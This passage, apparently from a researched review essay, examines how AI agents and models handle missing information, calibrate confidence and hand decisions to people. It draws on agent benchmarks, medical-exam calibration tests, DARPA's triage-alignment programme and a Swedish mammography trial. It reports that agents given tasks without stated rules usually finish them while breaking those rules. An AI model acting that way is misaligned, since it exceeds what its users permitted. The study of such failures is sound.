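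That example also shows why the figures may exaggerate the failure. A question about using the drug for bleeding in general is sensible, and nothing in it suggests that the user had tonsils in mind. Even a librarian might answer it without asking for more detail. An agent may also notice a gap without mentioning it, and Wen and colleagues would have counted that agent as unaware. They describe no real or simulated user who could reply to the agents, so GPT-5.4's questions could not lead to better reports.

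In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between gaps that stop an agent from finishing a task and gaps that don't. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the others either the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules about what the agent may do were vague or missing. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses (the software that decides what a model sees and carries out its tool calls). They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

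A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed the rules in the complete version, including any it had not been told. No one answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they substituted the average result that the same model and harness achieved on the complete version.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
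|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 99% | 76% | – |
| Goal vague | 26% | 94% | 25% | 32% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 92% | 12% | 37% |
| Context vague | 30% | 92% | 28% | 34% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Rules vague | 72% | 47% | 34% | 37% |
| Rules missing | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know the rules finishes as often as usual and breaks them. We can estimate roughly how often agents asked from the last column. When the rules were missing, no run succeeded unless the agent asked, so the whole estimated gain of 3.2 percentage points comes from runs with a question. Since about 76% of runs succeed with complete instructions, agents must have asked in only about 4% of runs. The same calculation for missing goals suggests they asked in nearly a third of runs, assuming those runs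 would otherwise have failed.

These agents are far less likely to ask about a gap that doesn't delay their work, so they seem to overlook much the same kind of uncertainty that Lipshitz and Strauss's definition leaves out.

The zero for missing rules is harsh, however, because an agent can't obey an unstated prohibition unless something in the situation hints at it. Some people would break such rules too, and the study had no human comparison group. Still, the result suggests that someone who gives an agent a task should state what it must not touch, and not count on being asked.

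A model that does best with complete instructions may not do best when information is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna came first and second out of five on the complete tasks, but fourth and fifth on the tasks with missing information. Accounting for estimated answers to their questions did not change the order.

### Noticing a gap and guessing anyway

When research agents did recognise a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Wen and colleagues tested four kinds of question with information removed. In three of them, these agents' reports lost more quality than those of agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Agents are probably more likely to mention a gap when it is large, and large gaps hurt the report more, so this result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Stating the assumption at least lets the user correct it if it is wrong,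 but only after they have waited for a long report on the wrong subject.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between having a doubt and acting on it. The researchers gave five language models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and had them state their confidence in each answer. The paper's subtitle mentions missing clinical information, but the researchers did not remove any information from the questions.

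In the first experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added increasingly strong warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure to take in uncertainty. But the questions were as complete as before, and the models answered them about as well. GPT-5 got 83% right without a warning and 84% with the strongest one, while its average confidence went from 81% to 80%. A larger drop in confidence would have made it less well calibrated. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was about 99% confident and 50% right without any warning, so its overconfidence had nothing to do with the warnings.

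In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as a mistake.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with at least 80% confidence | Average confidence, correct answer listed | Average confidence, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% | 91% | 86% |
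| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 42% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 19% | 81% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 83% | 91% | 97% |

(The figures for Llama are less reliable, because the paper also gives its total share of wrong answers as 80%, which is less than the share it got wrong with high confidence.)

GPT-5 chose a wrong answer more often than GPT-4o did, but with much lower confidence. Only 23% of its wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5's lower confidence therefore seems to reflect a problem with the options, even though the model usually picked one of them. A hospital could send a doctor every answer with a confidence below 80%. But GPT-5's average confidence was only 81% when the correct answer was among the options, so the doctor would probably also receive many correct answers.

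The wording of the new option makes the models look worse than they are. If a question describes an obvious case of malaria but doesn't list malaria as an answer, it still gives enough information for a diagnosis, so a good doctor might hesitate to choose "insufficient information". "None of these" would have been a fairer option. The experiment tests whether a model can reject a list of wrong answers, which is a useful skill, but not whether it would notice that a patient's blood pressure was missing from his notes. The models are also old by now, since the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

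*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a review that includes its own experiments, describes a similar problem in robots. It cites Yeke and colleagues, who found that robotic agents tended to go ahead with a task even when they were unsure of what they saw or whether the action was physically possible. Lin and colleagues point out that such a robot may estimate its uncertainty well but fail to use the estimate when choosing actions, in which case improving the estimate would not help.

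### How much do answers help, and what do agents ask?

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, studied what happens when an agent asks a question and gets a reply. In *LHAW*, they gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, used a language model to identify the pieces of information in each instruction, and deleted one or two. They then ran agents on the shortened instructions to see whether the deletion mattered. The resulting 285 tasks included some that agents always failed without the missing information and some in which they could infer it.

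Another language model simulated the user. It had the original instruction and the deleted passage, answered questions about that passage, and told the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. The table shows how often agents used the tool and the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Asked (tool-use tasks) | Solved without and with a user | Asked (code repair) | Solved without and with a user |
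|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

(Another table in the paper puts Gemini 3 Pro's result with a user on the tool-use tasks at 77%.)

On the tool-use tasks, getting answers to their questions restored roughly half of the performance the agents had lost. Pu and colleagues had kept only tasks that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all solved with complete instructions. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the models might have scored below 100% on a second attempt even with nothing missing. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, answers improved results by only 4 to 7 points, although GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of runs.

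The simulated user also makes asking look easier than it is, because it replies at once, knows exactly what is missing, and never misreads a question or changes its mind. The test can therefore show whether an agent asks when it has an obvious way to do so, and how much a correct answer helps it, but not whether a real customer would know the answer. It also doesn't account for the burden of interrupting the customer, which Pu and colleagues leave to future work.

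Agents seem less likely to notice that a detail is missing when vague wording stands in for it. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file", instead of deleting it, often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions. Estimates by Huang and colleagues suggest a similar effect for goals. Agents did better with a vague goal than with none when nobody answered their questions, but would have done better with none when someone did, because they asked more when the goal was missing.

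Pu and colleagues also used a language model to check the agents' questions for faults. It judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for more information than it needed in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, and that Gemini 3 Flash had asked for too little in 31%. It also faulted the way GPT-5.2 asked its questions in 97% of its runs, mostly for packing several questions into one. This may not be such a bad habit, since many people would rather get three questions in one message than be interrupted three times.

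How often an agent asks depends partly on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive or that the user was waiting to help. Over 300 runs, it asked the executive 124 questions, and the average share of each task's checks that it passed was 16.7 percentage points higher than with no user. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 142 extra questions therefore added less than half as much per question, on average, as the first 124, as expected if an agent asks its most useful questions first. The difference in question counts also means that a designer can change how often an agent asks with one sentence in its instructions.

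The harness also affects how often agents ask. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked in about 27% of runs with gaps when they used a harness called NullClaw, and in 9% to 11% with the other three. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points lower than that of OpenAI's Codex, because an agent that stops to wait for a reply hasn't finished its task. If the agents' questions had been answered, NullClaw would have been an estimated 6.4 points ahead. A company that chose between the two on raw scores would pick the one that asks less, much as Kalai and colleagues say developers end up with models that guess. But the estimate favors NullClaw, because it assumes that the answer to any question supplies all the missing information, including things the agent didn't ask about.

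An agent that can ask only one question also has to choose which one. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Deng and colleagues (2026) in which the agent picks the question whose answer should most reduce its doubt about what the user wants, measured in bits, and asks it only if the reduction is worth the interruption. Suppose an agent tidying a server thinks the user is equally likely to want the folders named by date or by client. That is one bit of doubt, and the agent would lose 1 point if it had to rename them later. It is also 95% sure that the user wants an old folder deleted, which leaves 0.29 bits of doubt. A correct deletion gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 100.

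If the agent considers only how many bits of uncertainty an answer would remove, it will ask about the names. That answer raises the expected result by 0.5 points, because the agent would otherwise guess wrong half the time. An answer about the deletion raises it ten times as much, from 4.5 points to 9.5. Lin and colleagues accept that only doubt relevant to the decision should count, and an agent needs some estimate of the stakes to tell which doubt is relevant.

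### Questions that come too late

A question can lose its value if the agent asks it too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 tasks from LHAW. They gave the agents no way to ask, and instead sent each one the missing information in a message that began with something like "By the way, I should have mentioned". The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task was expected to take, based on how many the same model took with complete instructions.

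They expected the timing to matter because an agent can't take back the work it has already done on a wrong assumption. If C is the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing information, then in their model

value of an answer now ≤ value of an answer at the start × (1 − C)

The goal affects almost every step, so C should rise quickly when the goal is missing. The location of a data file matters only for steps that use the data, and an agent can often find the file by searching.

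The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent learned the missing information | Goal was missing | Input data was missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. Learning about the data helped less, and its benefit faded more slowly after the first drop.

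In Gulati and colleagues' code repair tasks, learning a missing rule helped even when it came late. Agents solved 56% of the tasks with a missing rule if they never learned it, 81% if they learned it early, and 68% if they learned it 90% of the way through. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that information of any kind does more harm than good if it arrives in the second half of a task. In the table above, agents did clearly worse than with no information only when they received missing data 90% of the way through, and that might be chance, because each figure is based on at most 28 combinations of task and model.

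In a separate study, they let three models ask a simulated user questions at any time, in 100 sessions each on office tasks with something missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through. That would usually be too late for a question about the goal, though not always for one about data. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" for asking this often, which seems unfair, since every task lacked something and it didn't ask in nearly half the sessions. Agents could complete some of the tasks without help, but the ask rate alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 asked when it needed help.

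Pu and colleagues had tested the same three models on tasks from the same office benchmark and found much higher ask rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. The two teams selected different tasks and may have set up the agents differently. With a gap this large, an ask rate applies only to a model in a particular set-up, so one study's result doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash never asks. These models all date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

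### Can an agent tell that it is failing?

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing information, and the agent should stop before it wastes more time or does damage. To do that, it needs some sign that it is failing. Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent could tell from its own confidence. They ran two small open models on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent must find objects and put them in the right places within 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of its 512 attempts and Llama 3.1 8B in 32% of 416. At every step, the agent stated how sure it was of its next action and how likely it was to complete the task.

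Both agents became more overconfident about the task as time ran out. Qwen's forecasts were 12 points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama's went from 30 points too high to 83 points too high, so by the end it was predicting success more than 80% of the time in attempts that hardly ever succeeded.

The forecasts were also bad at separating success from failure. When a moment from a successful attempt was compared with one from a failed attempt, Qwen had given the successful attempt the higher chance 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and Llama had done so only 29% of the time. A rule based only on the number of steps taken was more accurate than the agents' own confidence. It was right 76% of the time for Qwen and 77% for Llama, because successful attempts tend to finish early.

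Adjusting the forecasts to match past results did not solve this. After the adjustment, Llama's forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated, but only because nearly all of them were about 11%. They were little help in choosing which attempts to stop, just as Doctor A's identical forecasts were little help in choosing which patients to send to the specialist.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step isn't a reliable way to estimate its chance of getting the whole task right. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, multiplying gives a 36% chance of getting them all right, assuming that mistakes are independent. But mistakes tend to cluster in the same attempts, which leaves more attempts free of them. For Qwen, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, while 62% of its attempts got that far without a mistake. So even an agent with perfectly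 calibrated confidence in each step would need another way to judge the whole task.

The first mistake usually came early, about a third of the way through an attempt for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models' confidence in the mistaken action was about 85%. In about 60% of these attempts, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but Qwen completed the task in only 10% of them and Llama in 8%. Lin and colleagues think the agents had used too many steps recovering from the mistake. Harder tasks probably also led to earlier mistakes, so some of these attempts might have failed anyway.

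Larger models may give better warnings. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 questions whose answers it could look up in a few steps. It was overconfident at every stage, by about 25 points early on, but its forecasts distinguished success from failure better than the number of steps did. They did not test it on long tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

Even a reliable warning that an agent will probably fail doesn't show what would help. Suppose two agents each have an 80% chance of failing. One doesn't know which customer the user means and could find out by asking. The other has already sent a refund to the wrong customer, and asking won't get the money back. A rule to intervene whenever the chance of failure passes some level would treat them alike. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose argument Lin and colleagues adopt, say that an agent should instead estimate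 how much each possible intervention would improve the result. This extends the value of information to cover stopping and handing over as well as asking.

Pan and colleagues (2026), also in Lin's review, use a similar principle to teach agents when to stop. They reward an agent for stopping if it would have failed, and penalise it for stopping if it would have succeeded. With ordinary scoring, an agent that gives up on a hopeless task gets the same score as one that continues to the last step and fails.

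## Does building experts' habits into an AI improve it?

Besides rewarding agents for stopping at the right time, researchers have tried to teach machines about doubt by having them copy how much people's answers vary, how sure individuals say they are, and how particular medics rank one patient against another.

### Training on disagreement

A network that classifies photographs usually learns from examples with one correct label each. A small, blurred picture of a vehicle might look like a car to most people and a truck to the rest, but its label is just "automobile". For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 online workers sort 10,000 pictures into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, and collected about 51 answers for each picture. They used the share of people who chose each category as the label, so the blurred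 vehicle might be labelled 80% "automobile" and 20% "truck".

During training, the network's penalty for each picture is

−Σ (category's share of the label) × log(network's probability for that category)

The table shows how the choice of label changes the penalty.

| Network's probabilities | Penalty with the label "automobile" | Penalty with the 80–20 label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% automobile, 20% truck | 0.22 | 0.50 |
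| 99% automobile, 1% truck | 0.01 | 0.93 |

With the single label, the network always does better by becoming more certain, but with the 80–20 label it does best by giving the two categories 80% and 20%.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on each sort of label. The human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on pictures similar to those used in training. On a deliberately unfamiliar set, in which a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The effect on confidence was larger, with networks trained on human labels much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their confidence therefore better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

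These networks had learned from only 9,000 pictures. When the researchers first trained networks on 50,000 pictures with ordinary labels and then added the human labels, they reported no loss of accuracy but did not claim a gain. The networks' probabilities still improved. The human labels gave limited protection against pictures altered to fool a network. They raised accuracy for five of the eight networks under a simple attack, but a stronger attack cut accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% with ordinary labels.

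The improvement might come from making labels less definite, regardless of how people classify a particular picture. To check, Peterson and colleagues also gave every picture in a category the same label, based on the average of people's answers for that category. Networks trained on labels for individual pictures were better at predicting how people would classify new ones. But when the researchers scored the networks' probabilities against the correct answers on a separate set of photographs, at least two of the eight networks did slightly better with the category averages. Some of the benefit therefore comes from learning which categories resemble each other, such as cars and trucks, and that should take far fewer than 51 opinions on every picture.

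### Asking people how sure they are

A vote can also hide doubt. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) points out that if everyone is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another, they will all vote for the first, and the result will look like complete certainty.

Suppose five people look at the blurred vehicle and put the chance that it is an automobile at 45%, 55%, 60%, 60% and 65%. The table shows three labels a researcher could give the picture.

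| Label | Automobile | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 100% | 0% |
| Share of votes | 80% | 20% |
| Average stated probability | 57% | 43% |

Collins and colleagues had 248 people state such probabilities for 1,000 of Peterson's pictures, mostly ones on which the earlier workers had disagreed. Each person named the most likely category and its probability, could do the same for a second category, and marked any they considered impossible. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers divided the other 10% among the categories that person had not ruled out.

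Labels from about six people per picture worked nearly as well as votes from 51. The networks' calibration error was 0.203 with these labels, 0.201 with the votes and 0.277 with single labels. The cost falls by less than the number of people does, because each person takes much longer to answer.

In the same comparison, training on what Collins and colleagues call uniform labels also cut the calibration error to 0.203. These labels apparently give every category the same probability, so they contain no information about the picture. A network trained on them was worse than one trained on people's probabilities at predicting how other people would classify new pictures. This suggests that discouraging certainty may be enough to improve calibration, but that a network needs people's answers to learn which mistakes are plausible.

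People can also be unsure when they correct a machine. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied models that first estimate features a person would recognise, such as a lesion on a chest X-ray, and then use them to reach an answer. If a radiologist thinks the model has missed a lesion, she can correct that feature and the model will revise its answer. Designers usually assume that she is certain and right. A more careful design would let her enter 60% if she thinks a lesion is only slightly more likely than not.

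The researchers simulated such corrections on chest X-rays and on images of handwritten digits that the model had to add up. Models trained only on definite features benefited much less from corrections when the person was even slightly unsure. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an unsure correction contains less information. But models trained on uncertain features recovered part of it, so some of the loss came from training without intermediate values. Too much uncertainty in training made the models worse again.

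Real doubts are harder to use because people often express them in words. Collins and colleagues also worked with bird photographs whose annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The designer has to convert these words into numbers, and the model's performance depends on which number the designer chooses for "probably".

These experiments show that information about doubt can improve a model, but they provide little evidence about experts. Online workers labelled Peterson's pictures, which showed everyday objects. Fifty radiologists might provide more useful labels, but if they had all learned in training to overlook the same sign, they would agree on the wrong answer and the model would learn to give that answer with high confidence.

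### Copying a medic's priorities

People who disagree about a blurred vehicle can't all be right, but medics who disagree about whom to treat first may all be competent and simply have different priorities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, set up the In the Moment programme to build systems that can match a particular person's priorities in such cases. In *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, DARPA hypothesises that people will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to such a system. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as this willingness to delegate.

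In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) chose six attributes to copy, based on earlier research and interviews with triage experts. They used cognitive task analysis, the family of methods that includes Klein's interview about past incidents. One attribute is protocol focus, the tendency to follow rules even when this seems wasteful. Two medics with the same information and medical knowledge might choose differently because one feels bound by the protocol and the other is willing to make an exception. Another attribute is risk aversion, a preference for actions whose results vary less, even if those results are somewhat worse on average.

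Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios, each with options that a person high or low in one of the attributes would choose. In one, six wounded people arrive at a field hospital where the medic has a single inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three patients himself, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant, with a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. In the answer key, splitting the patients is the risk-averse choice.

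Suppose the high, low and moderate chances are 90%, 10% and 50%. Both plans then save three people on average. The chance that fewer than three survive is 20% if the medic splits the patients and 34% if he doesn't, so splitting them makes the total more predictable. But it also leaves three people with only a 10% chance, and a medic who worried most about abandoning a patient might think it the reckless choice. An instruction to be "risk-averse" is therefore as unclear as one to be "cautious".

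To steer a language model toward an attribute such as high risk aversion, Hu and colleagues added a definition of the attribute to its instructions, with a description of how someone high or low in it behaves. They also tried a weighted vote. If the target is high risk aversion, the model answers five times with the "high" description and five times with the "low" one. An option gains a point for each "high" answer that picks it and loses a point for each "low" answer that does. If four "high" answers and three "low" ones favor splitting the patients, that option scores 4 − 3 = 1. Treating everyone together scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model splits them.

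Alignment accuracy, the measure of success, is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the option the key assigns to the target. The table gives averages over the six attributes, first for high targets and then for low ones.

| Model | No steering | Description only | Description and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 49%, 51% | 80%, 76% | 83%, 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 55%, 46% | 73%, 64% | 81%, 85% |
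| Falcon 7B | 61%, 39% | 58%, 39% | 47%, 49% |

Steering worked well on two of these models and failed on Falcon. The figures without steering average about 50% because a model that gives the same answer whatever the target will be right for one target and wrong for its opposite. They therefore don't measure how well the models decide.

The answer key also reflects what the people who wrote the scenarios thought a risk-averse or rule-following person would do. One of them assigned each label, and at least one other researcher reviewed it. High accuracy therefore shows that the model follows the definitions, but not that it decides as experienced medics do.

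A model can also pick the right option for the wrong reason. When Hu and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards high risk aversion, it split the six patients, but its explanation was that treating them all together would probably lower the overall survival rate. If that were true, a medic who wanted to save the most people would split them too, whatever her attitude to risk. Alignment accuracy measures only the choice, so a model that has adopted an attitude scores the same as one that chose the same option for another reason.

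*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same scenarios, using a description without the weighted vote. Average accuracy for four language models ranged from 65.7% to 75.3%. Two versions of Kaleido, a model designed to judge which values bear on a choice and whether they support it, scored 80.7% and 82.6%. Llama 3.3 70B (74.1%) did no better than a Mistral model a tenth of its size (75.0%), although Hu and colleagues had seen early signs that larger models were easier to steer. The table shows the range for the four language models on each attribute.

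| Attribute | Someone high in it | Scenarios | Accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when this seems wasteful | 3 | 67–83% |
| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group or past actions | 6 | 58–83% |
| Risk aversion | Prefers results that vary less | 8 | 50–88% |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient | 12 | 75–88% |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or were not to blame | 12 | 67–83% |
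| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 | 64–74% |

Some of these differences depend on very few answers. With three scenarios and two targets, 83% on protocol focus means five correct answers out of six. Risk aversion, the attribute closest to how people handle uncertainty, had the widest range. Qwen2.5 32B scored 88% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 50%, which it could have got by ignoring the instruction.

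### Do people delegate to a machine that resembles them?

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a later version in which the language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute but no longer chooses between them. A simple calculation picks the option closest to the person's profile. If a medic scores 0.8 for risk aversion and two options are rated 0.9 and 0.3, the system picks the one rated 0.9. This makes the system easier to check, because a medic who disagrees with the choice can see whether the ratings or his own profile caused it.

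McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested the programme's hypothesis on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They assessed each participant's priorities, then showed them decisions by three systems: one steered towards those priorities, one steered away from them and one not steered.

Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems were steered on one attribute and 0.23 when they were steered on several, so resemblance accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Resemblance had a clearer effect on delegation. Participants chose the system steered towards them over the unsteered one 85% of the time, which is also the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from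 60%. But they had to choose one of the two, so the result doesn't show how many would have preferred to keep the decision themselves.

The attributes had also changed by this stage. McVay and colleagues measured how much people favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, how much they favour their own military unit, how much they protect their own safety, and whether they look for more casualties or stay with the current ones. Only the last has much to do with uncertainty, although DARPA lists how experts handle uncertainty as an example of what it wants to copy.

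Willingness to delegate isn't evidence that the system decides well. A medic who favours his own unit may be happy to rely on a machine that does the same, even though its bias could harm a badly wounded soldier from another unit. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' scenarios, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model treated the thief first. After the researchers steered it towards moral desert (what people deserve), it treated the other person first, and they scored this as a success.

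The programme's defenders could reply that when people disagree purely about values, there is no result they would all call better. DARPA deliberately defines the attributes as separate from an expert's competence. But one of its examples is how much information experts need before they decide, which affects how many patients survive. A medic who waits too long for information is making a mistake, even if other medics make it too. Kitware's team used simulated patients with realistic injuries and vital signs, so researchers could count how many survive under each profile. But the figures that Kitware and McVay and colleagues report are about alignment, trust and delegation.

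A perfect copy of a medic would also be no use as a second opinion, because it would always make the same decision as the medic. It would still be useful when the medic is absent or has too many patients, and McVay and colleagues suggest using the systems as an emergency back-up. They also suggest that such systems could represent a patient's priorities. The case for copying is stronger here, because the patient has to live with the result.

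### Why copy experts at all?

The main objection to copying experts is that their habits include their mistakes. A model that reproduced the internists' confidence on hard cases would be as misleading as they were. The health professionals in Rwanda wanted far more certainty before treating tuberculosis than their own estimates of the harms justified. A model trained on their decisions would leave many patients with tuberculosis untreated, and copying those decisions more accurately would make the problem worse.

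Many habits also exist because people have little time and limited memory. The fire commander takes the first plan that seems good enough partly because he can't compare twenty while a building burns, but a computer may be able to. A machine that imitated people's inconsistency would also lose one of the main advantages formulas have over clinicians.

But some habits are useful more because of the problem than because of human limits. Even someone with a perfect memory could be wrong about an act that is hard to reverse, so it makes sense for them to prepare for a bad outcome and to check whether new facts fit their current explanation. Machines have limits too. The agents in the simulated household, for example, had a fixed number of steps for each task, so a habit that helps people under time pressure might also help such an agent.

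Designers can often use experts' knowledge without copying their decisions. CoDoC, for example, could send clinicians the cases they were good at, whether or not the clinicians would have asked to see them. Copying is easier to justify when nobody ever finds out the right answer, or when the question is what a particular person wants.

### Doubts that resist numbers

All of these projects turn human judgement into numbers, as probabilities or as scores for attributes. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that much professional uncertainty can't be properly expressed this way. They accept that a doctor can often put a number on a diagnosis, such as a 70% chance of a bacterial infection. They object to quantifying what they call hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises when people can reasonably interpret the same situation in different ways. More information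 may not resolve it.

Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide how to read symptoms that trauma may have altered, whether to ask directly, and what to write in the records when disclosure could put the patient in danger. They think a system that reports only probabilities for separate illnesses would draw attention away from these questions, and that doctors who relied on it might in time lose the ability to notice them. They also worry that a number can end a discussion in which a profession would otherwise have worked out what good care requires.

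The system would suggest that the pattern of visits deserves attention and that the patient may need more time to talk. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when the message should appear and how to word it, and revise it as they learned more.

The best reply is that the doctor still has to act, and that part of her doubt is about a fact, namely whether someone is abusing the patient. Suppose she puts the chance at 20%, and that asking in private would do ten units of good if there is abuse and one unit of harm, through embarrassment and lost trust, if there is not. Her 20% is above the action threshold of 1/11, or about 9%, so she should ask. If she decides without a number, she still acts as though the chance were above or below some threshold, but nobody can check that judgment.

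The calculation also shows where Delacroix and colleagues are right. Suppose the patient's partner can read her records online. If he is abusive, writing down the suspicion could provoke more violence, so the more likely the abuse, the stronger the case against recording it there. The 20% chance that gives the doctor a reason to ask about abuse is therefore also a reason to keep the suspicion out of those records. A doctor who knew the probability but hadn't considered who reads the records could do serious harm.

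The proposal by Delacroix and colleagues would need numbers too. Software can't display a message about a pattern of visits until someone has defined the pattern, perhaps as six visits in a year without a diagnosis. The group that writes this rule is choosing a threshold, even if the doctor never sees a percentage. The group would also need to know how often the message was right, because doctors who saw it for 200 patients and found abuse in only two might start to ignore it. Delacroix and colleagues offer no experiment showing that probabilities weaken doctors' judgement or that the proposed messages would protect it, though a hospital could test both.

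Their distinction also limits what a model can learn from disagreement. If 80 of 100 people say a blurred vehicle is a car, 80% may be a reasonable estimate of the chance that it is one. But if 80 of 100 doctors would record a suspicion of abuse, 80% is only the share who would record it. The other 20 may have thought about who else could read the records.

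## What happens when AI systems hand decisions to people in practice?

Researchers have used old records or simulated experts to test most rules for when an AI should hand a case to a person. Handing over cases is harder in a working service, because staff know that a machine chose their cases and many cases can arrive at once. Hospitals, a taxi company and software developers now have some experience with handovers in these conditions.

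### Which mammograms need a second reader?

The largest test so far is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI.

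In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to Hospital Healthcare Europe, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the program never cleared a woman by itself. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologists could see the score and the program's marks on suspicious areas, according to Springer Medicine.

| | AI group (53,043 women) | Standard group (52,872 women) |
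|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. It also cut the number of readings by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. That is a large saving, since breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University notes. (An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women put the increase in cancers found at about 20% and could not rule out chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the trial's three analyses separately because they cover different women and outcomes.)

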